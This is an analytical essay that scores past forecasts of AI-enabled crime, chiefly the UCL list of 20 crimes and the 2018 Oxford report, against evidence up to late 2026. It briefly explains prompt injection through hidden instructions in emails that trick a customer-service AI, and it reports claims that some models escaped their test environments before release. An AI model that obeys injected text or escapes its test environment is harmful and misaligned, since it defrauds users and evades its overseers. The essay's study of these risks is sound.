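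The top six crimes were audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Impersonation ranked first. The bottom six were exploiting biased algorithms, using burglar robots, evading AI detection, posting fake reviews, stalking with the help of AI, and forging art or music, which ranked last.

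The Oxford group's report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), covered only technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The prediction that existing threats would expand is close to a history-based forecast. Phishing emails tailored to one victim already worked, but researching each victim took skilled labour. If AI makes that labour cheaper, attackers should send more of these emails and be less selective about their targets.

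Brundage and colleagues illustrated their claims with 19 short scenarios. They gave no probabilities and said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Several of the digital scenarios still look accurate, including chatbots that win a victim's trust through long conversations, automated searches for software flaws, and programs that negotiate with ransomware victims.

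By 2026 all three had happened to some degree. In *Artificial intelligence*, TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts a record 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than double the previous year, and partly attributes the increase to AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It also finds that criminals use AI throughout ransomware attacks, from choosing targets to negotiating, but not yet in laundering. Brundage and colleagues had expected criminals to automate both conversations with victims and the handling of payments. So far the evidence supports the first prediction much better than the second, which fits the idea that moving the money is the bottleneck.

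The physical scenarios have been less accurate. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. There seems to be no criminal case like it, and none in which a criminal used a coordinated swarm of drones.

The forecast was also too early. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack in early 2018, though 62% of people surveyed at a security conference expected one within a year. The five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The technology had largely arrived by then, but criminals did not use it widely for hacking until 2026. The group was right about the kind of crime, and its error about the date matters less for a general warning than for a police budget.

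### Twenty threats and what became of them

The UCL list is better for scoring because it is ranked. The organisers refer to 18 categories but describe 20 crimes, and the tally below uses all 20.

The three-part test for old crimes works badly for terrorism and crimes motivated by politics or spite, because they often involve no payment to match. Applied strictly, it would class a driverless car attack as new, although people have driven cars into crowds for decades. The table marks such items "disputed", and the hit rates are calculated twice, counting these items once as old and once as new.

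"Common" means that agencies or researchers describe many cases involving AI, "rare" that there are some cases or only weak signs of them, and "absent" that no criminal case seems to be on record. The evidence for these labels is uneven. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that incident reports rarely specify which AI models criminals used. Some crimes would also leave few traces, such as corrupting a model's training data, because the person responsible would not want anybody to notice.

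| Threat | UCL rank | Closest earlier crime | Test | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | Caller posing as a relative in trouble | Old | Common |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Driving into a crowd | Disputed | Absent |
| Tailored phishing | High | Swindling letters written for one target | Old | Common |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Sabotage, but not through a machine's errors | New | Rare |
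| Large-scale blackmail | High | Blackmail | Old | Rare |
| AI-written fake news | High | Propaganda and hoaxes | Disputed | Common |
| Military robots in criminal hands | Medium | Use of stolen military weapons | Disputed | Absent |
| "Snake oil" sold as AI | Medium | Worthless shares and cures | Old | Common |
| Poisoning training data | Medium | None close | New | Absent |
| Hacking with systems that learn | Medium | Hacking | Old | Common |
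| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Bombs on remote-controlled drones | Disputed | Absent outside war |
| Cutting people off from online services | Medium | Mass false complaints | Disputed | Absent |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Forged identity papers | Old | Rare |
| Trading to wreck a market | Medium | None outside fiction | New | Absent |
| Exploiting biased algorithms | Low | Rigging search rankings | Old | Common |
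| Burglar robots | Low | Burglary | Old | Absent |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Destroying evidence | Disputed | Rare |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Paid fake reviews | Old | Common |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Stalking | Disputed | Rare |
| Forged art and music | Low | Art forgery | Old | Rare |

The ranks come from the workshop, but one coder judged the last three columns in December 2026, when the outcomes were already known. That breaks the test's rules, which require two coders and a description of the old crime written in advance. Recoding the table would be a good first check on the hit rates.

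| Group | Items | Common | Common or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (disputed items left out) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 9 (90%) |
| Disputed or new | 10 | 1 (10%) | 4 (40%) |
| Old or disputed | 17 | 7 (41%) | 12 (71%) |
| New (disputed items left out) | 3 | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) |
| Ranked high | 6 | 3 (50%) | 5 (83%) |
| Ranked medium | 8 | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) |
| Ranked low | 6 | 2 (33%) | 5 (83%) |
| All | 20 | 7 (35%) | 13 (65%) |

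On the strict count, items with an old ancestor were six times as likely to become common as items without one. The delegates' high-ranked items became common more often than their low-ranked ones, but only by 50% to 33%, and the two groups tie if rare cases count as hits. If the seven common crimes had been scattered at random among the 20 items, the ten items with ancestors would have included at least six of them about 3% of the time, and the six high-ranked items would have included at least three about 34% of the time. So the ancestor rule did better than chance on this count, but the ranking didn't clearly do so.

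However, the result depends on how a few items are coded. If the disputed items count as old, only three new ones remain, and three items picked at random would include no common crime about a quarter of the time. The forecast based on ancestors is right in direction under both counts, but the second count provides hardly any evidence for it.

The "common" rating is least secure for fake reviews and snake oil. The FTC banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, in 2024, but nobody seems to have counted them. Snake oil depends on the victim believing in AI, and the swindler need not use any. If neither counts as common, 40% of the old items are common against 10% of the rest, and 50% of the high-ranked items are common against 14% of the rest. The delegates' ranking then does slightly better than the ancestor rule.

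In the other direction, blackmail, face recognition, stalking and forgery could arguably be reclassified from rare to common. For blackmail, the FBI received more than twice as many AI-related complaints about extortion as about phishing. But the workshop meant software that searches huge amounts of personal data for each victim's secret, and there is little sign of such software in use. Reclassifying all four would raise the score of the old items to 90%, compared with 20% for the rest. The high-ranked items would score 67%, compared with 50% for the others.

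The severity ranking also mixed how likely a crime was with how bad it would be, so it was not quite a forecast. The achievability rating comes closer, though the organisers described it for only some of the crimes. They presented five as clearly achievable (impersonation, driverless attacks, tailored phishing, fake news and snake oil), and four of these became common. Of the seven others for which they reported low or doubtful achievability, only hacking with systems that learn became common.

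Four out of five against one out of seven is as good as the result from history. The delegates seem to have been good at judging what criminals could do, but much of that skill was lost when the formula combined their judgments with harm.

### Impersonation, phishing and fake reviews

The panel's best forecasts were of impersonation and tailored phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes criminals using AI in phishing emails and in fake audio and video. UNICRI's *The cyberpsychology of AI-enabled cybercrime* (2026), from a United Nations crime research institute, concludes that victims now face "hyper-personalized attacks, with minimal costs to the attackers". The delegates also foresaw that, with AI, criminals would no longer have to choose between sending a few careful emails and millions of crude ones. One of their examples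 was a faked video call from a child to an elderly parent.

They were less accurate about how large each crime would become. Impersonation ranked first, but by the FBI's count, distress scams, which rely on impersonation, cost victims less than a hundredth as much in 2025 as AI-related investment fraud. Neither investment fraud nor romance fraud had its own item on the UCL list, though both are confidence games that a forecaster who had studied the wire would have looked for.

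Another set of experts listed AI crimes that were already under way. According to BABL AI's *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, found AI in phishing, malicious software, child sexual abuse images, romance scams and financial fraud. The UCL list had items for phishing and malicious software.

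Fake reviews ranked low because each campaign would do little harm, which is a reasonable way to decide which crimes deserve the most police attention. But criminals on the forums got the most out of AI in schemes of this kind. Hughes and colleagues found that the rigging of search results, the nearest thing to the workshop's item on biased algorithms, was one of the few areas where AI had seriously disrupted existing practice. The organisers had noted that people already rigged rankings and faked reviews, and that AI would make this easier. These old crimes were therefore easy to predict, even though their severity scores put them at the bottom of the list.

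### Why nobody has used a driverless car

The delegates thought driverless cars would appeal to terrorists because one person could launch several attacks without recruiting drivers. They rated the attacks as highly achievable but noted an attacker would have to override the cars' safety systems.

Meanwhile, attacks with ordinary cars continued. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counted 27 worldwide in the seven months from November 2024. *Into the Crowd* (Rodde and Olmstead, 2025) examined 18 terrorist rammings in Western countries between January 2014 and March 2025, none of which involved a self-driving vehicle. The attackers owned the vehicle in nine cases, rented it in seven and stole it in two.

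A history-based forecaster would have asked what limited the old crime, and it doesn't seem to have been a shortage of drivers. Most people can drive, renting a car is cheap, and many of the attackers were willing to die. A driverless car would remove an obstacle that hardly mattered and add a hard technical problem. None of the workshop's four ratings captured this, because achievability measures whether a crime can be done, not whether the criminal has an easier way to do it.

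The nearest case came before the workshop and involved no AI. In 2017, police in Sheffield arrested a man who was in the early stages of testing a remote-controlled car with an explosive device, according to Harley's *Man found guilty of plotting remote-controlled car terror attack in UK*.

Driverless taxis may also have a guardian in the company that operates them. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the operator of a driverless taxi service called the police after noticing two passengers handling an assault rifle. This is only one incident, but an attacker who rents an ordinary car has no company watching the inside of it. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies terrorism, told Good Morning America after the New Orleans attack of January 2025 that self-driving cars could make some attacks impossible and others possible.

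Burglary is as old as any crime on the list, and the workshop imagined burglar robots, small machines that would slip through a letterbox to fetch keys. These count as an old crime under the test, but nobody seems to have used them. As with cars and terrorism, AI offered burglars help with something they could already do easily. An old precedent is a good reason to look at a crime, but the forecast also depends on whether the technology removes the main obstacle to committing it.

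### The crime missing from the list

None of the 20 items covers making fake sexual images of real people or AI-made images of child abuse, though some of the workshop's examples come close. The organisers mentioned blackmail with fake video, and they compared large-scale blackmail to emails whose senders falsely claim to have compromising footage. Under evading AI detection, they mentioned hiding pornographic material from automated filters.

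The Oxford group made the same omission, although face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread while it was writing its report. Brundage and colleagues discussed the videos under political security, as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw on video, but did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared in them.

These images now make up a large part of illegal AI use. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes Operation Cumberland, in which police in 19 countries pursued an online platform for AI-generated child abuse images in 2025 and arrested many people linked to it. It also notes that sexual deepfakes of adults are illegal in jurisdictions that ban image-based sexual abuse, which mainly targets women. The pictures that X's image generator produced in early 2026 led some critics to call for a ban on X.

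The panel may have missed AI-generated sexual images because they seem to harm one person at a time. The UCL organisers reported that delegates tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many, and put stalking near the bottom because they saw no way to commit it on a large scale. AI made sexual images easy enough to produce that they could harm very many people individually.

A forecast based on history could have predicted this crime, but not with every method. Morris's panel had already listed doctored sexual images of children, and AI removed the time and skill that doctoring took. A forecaster who started from that item would probably have predicted growth. But most of these images would have counted as new under the three-part test, because the maker often neither lies to the victim nor asks for money. A starting list of frauds, thefts and robberies would have left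 out the crime. A history-based forecast therefore needs a list of old offences that includes sexual and violent ones.

### How fair the comparison is

The panel's 15 years run to about 2034, so the seven absent crimes have more than seven years left to appear. Robbery at cash machines took longer than that to become a serious problem. If attacks with driverless cars became common by 2034 and nothing else changed, the high-ranked items would score four out of six. The ancestor rule would do worse on the strict count, because the test does not class attacks with driverless cars as an old crime.

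The two methods were not really independent, because a group that imagines threats draws on its memory of past ones. The panel's best predictions, impersonation and phishing, were old crimes that delegates knew about, and swindlers were already sending phishing emails when the workshop met. Some of the panel's success therefore came from its knowledge of past crimes.

The ancestor rule, however, only sorted a list that the panel had drawn up. On its own it would have produced the big confidence games that the panel left out, but it probably wouldn't have suggested poisoning the data a machine learns from. The tally shows that history was useful for filtering ideas, but it doesn't test whether history can produce them.

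The result also has a simpler explanation. Nine of the ten old items, all except burglar robots, are crimes that somebody can commit for profit entirely from a computer. Six of those nine (67%) became common, slightly better than the ancestor rule's 60%. AI arrived first as software for text, pictures and code, and criminals mostly want money, so a forecaster who knew no history could have guessed that profitable online crimes would become common. History does help to explain why these crimes grow when labour gets cheaper, but 20 items are too few to tell the two rules apart.

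### Agents that remove the labour limit

Every time a new technology revived an old crime, people still had to do at least one step. If AI agents could do every step, those earlier revivals would be a poor guide to how far fraud could grow.

The effect of partly automating a crime can be worked out. Let s be the share of a gang's work that AI takes over at almost no cost. If the gang moves everyone to the remaining work, the most it can grow is:

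**growth = 1 / (1 − s)**

In the Myanmar compound where 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, automating that work would let the same number of people handle about 7.7 times as many victims. Automating 99% of all the work would raise the limit to 100 times as many, and automating all of it would remove the limit set by labour. Automating the last few per cent would therefore raise the limit far more than automating the first 87%.

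Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version, in which one person runs a whole criminal business from a packaged set of tools, the "Stand-Alone Complex". They contrast it with "vibercrime", in which chatbots make some tasks easier but don't change the structure of the business. Up to July 2026, they found much more vibercrime.

The first has a partial precedent. In the 1980s most computer criminals built their own tools. Since the 2000s they have been able to rent them, which has let low-paid staff with almost no technical skill do some of the work. Renting greatly expanded the trade, but it still needed people to run the service, find customers and collect the money.

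A history-based forecaster can reply that labour was never the only limit, since even a fully automated gang has to move the money. This seems right for the next few years. But the reply weakens if AI agents learn to open accounts and move money, and a forecaster can't predict from the history of the telephone when that will happen.

### AI systems as victims

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses a scheme by Hayward and Maas that divides AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. Nearly everything in the record so far is crime with AI. Maras still treats crimes by AI as an anticipated category.

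Crimes against AI have the weakest precedents among older crimes. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign exploits an error that no human driver would make. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks on such weaknesses to become more typical as AI spread. *Beyond the Vehicle*, a blog post from VicOne, a company that sells car security, mentions a possible early case, a coordinated disruption involving several driverless taxis that caused traffic congestion in San Francisco in October 2025.

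Some attacks on AI resemble older crimes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email, to make it reveal information or take an action. If the attacker tricks a customer service program into sending a refund to the wrong person, the lie and the payment are the same as when a swindler fools a clerk. This would count as an old crime under the three-part test, and if history is a guide, it will grow as companies let such programs handle money.

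The scale of AI crime has no such precedent. A swindler has to fool clerks one at a time, and one clerk's mistake can put the others on guard. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that when many machines run identical software, a single attack could make them all fail at once. A forecaster could therefore identify the crime correctly and still badly underestimate the damage.

### Catastrophes with no past cases

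The strongest argument against forecasting from history concerns misuse that would be extremely rare and extremely destructive, such as a large attack on power grids or with a biological weapon that AI helped to create. The reference class for AI-enabled catastrophes is empty, but that is almost no evidence that the base rate is near zero, because chatbots have been widely available for only about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe had been as high as 53% in each of those years, four years without one would still have happened about 5% of the time.

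Even when past cases exist, they can mislead forecasters. In Rodde and Olmstead's account, a supporter of Islamic State killed a Canadian soldier with a car in October 2014, and the next terrorist ramming in the West came in January 2016. A projection from those two attacks would not have predicted the truck attack in Nice that July, which killed 86 people, or 57% of the deaths in the 18 attacks Rodde and Olmstead count. Seven attacks followed in 2017, more than in any other year, and they think publicity for the Nice and Berlin attacks encouraged copycats. A single extreme case can therefore cause most of the harm and also change how often later cases occur.

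Brier scores barely separate a forecaster who rules out a catastrophe from one who warns of it. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance at zero and another at 0.1%. In a quiet year they score 0 and 0.000001, and if the catastrophe happens they score 1 and 0.998. But if it would kill a million people, a 0.1% yearly chance means an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which is enough to justify spending a lot on prevention. The UCL formula has a similar weakness, since it pushes any crime that seems hard to achieve down the list regardless of the harm.

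Brundage and colleagues offered some reason for calm. They expected governments and big companies to adopt the best defences first because these organisations have the most to lose, and they concluded that the most massive attacks, such as those on facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction, were also the least likely. But they added that the risk would depend on whether attacks or defences developed faster. Their argument is reasonable for targets like these, but it applies less well to an attacker who uses AI to make a weapon and aims it at an ordinary city.

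Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that talk of AI escaping control and seizing infrastructure helps companies attract investment and encourages rules that only large firms can meet. Both may be true, but people's motives for giving a warning are poor evidence of whether it is correct. They also left out states and serious organised crime, which would be better placed to cause a catastrophe. They concede that a few models had escaped their test environments before release.

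History can still help with parts of the problem. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than such a weapon could have killed. The cult had money and trained scientists but struggled to make and spread the gas. A forecaster can ask which steps held back groups like this and whether AI makes those steps easier.

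Testing can make up for some of the missing record. The UK AI Security Institute ran 20,088 tests on 14 language models, using requests that matched each stage of a fraud or cyberattack, and found that safeguards significantly affected how much useful help the models gave. The method could be applied to other crimes. However, it measures what help a model would provide, not how many people want to use it, so it can show that a step has become easier but can't give the probability of an attack.
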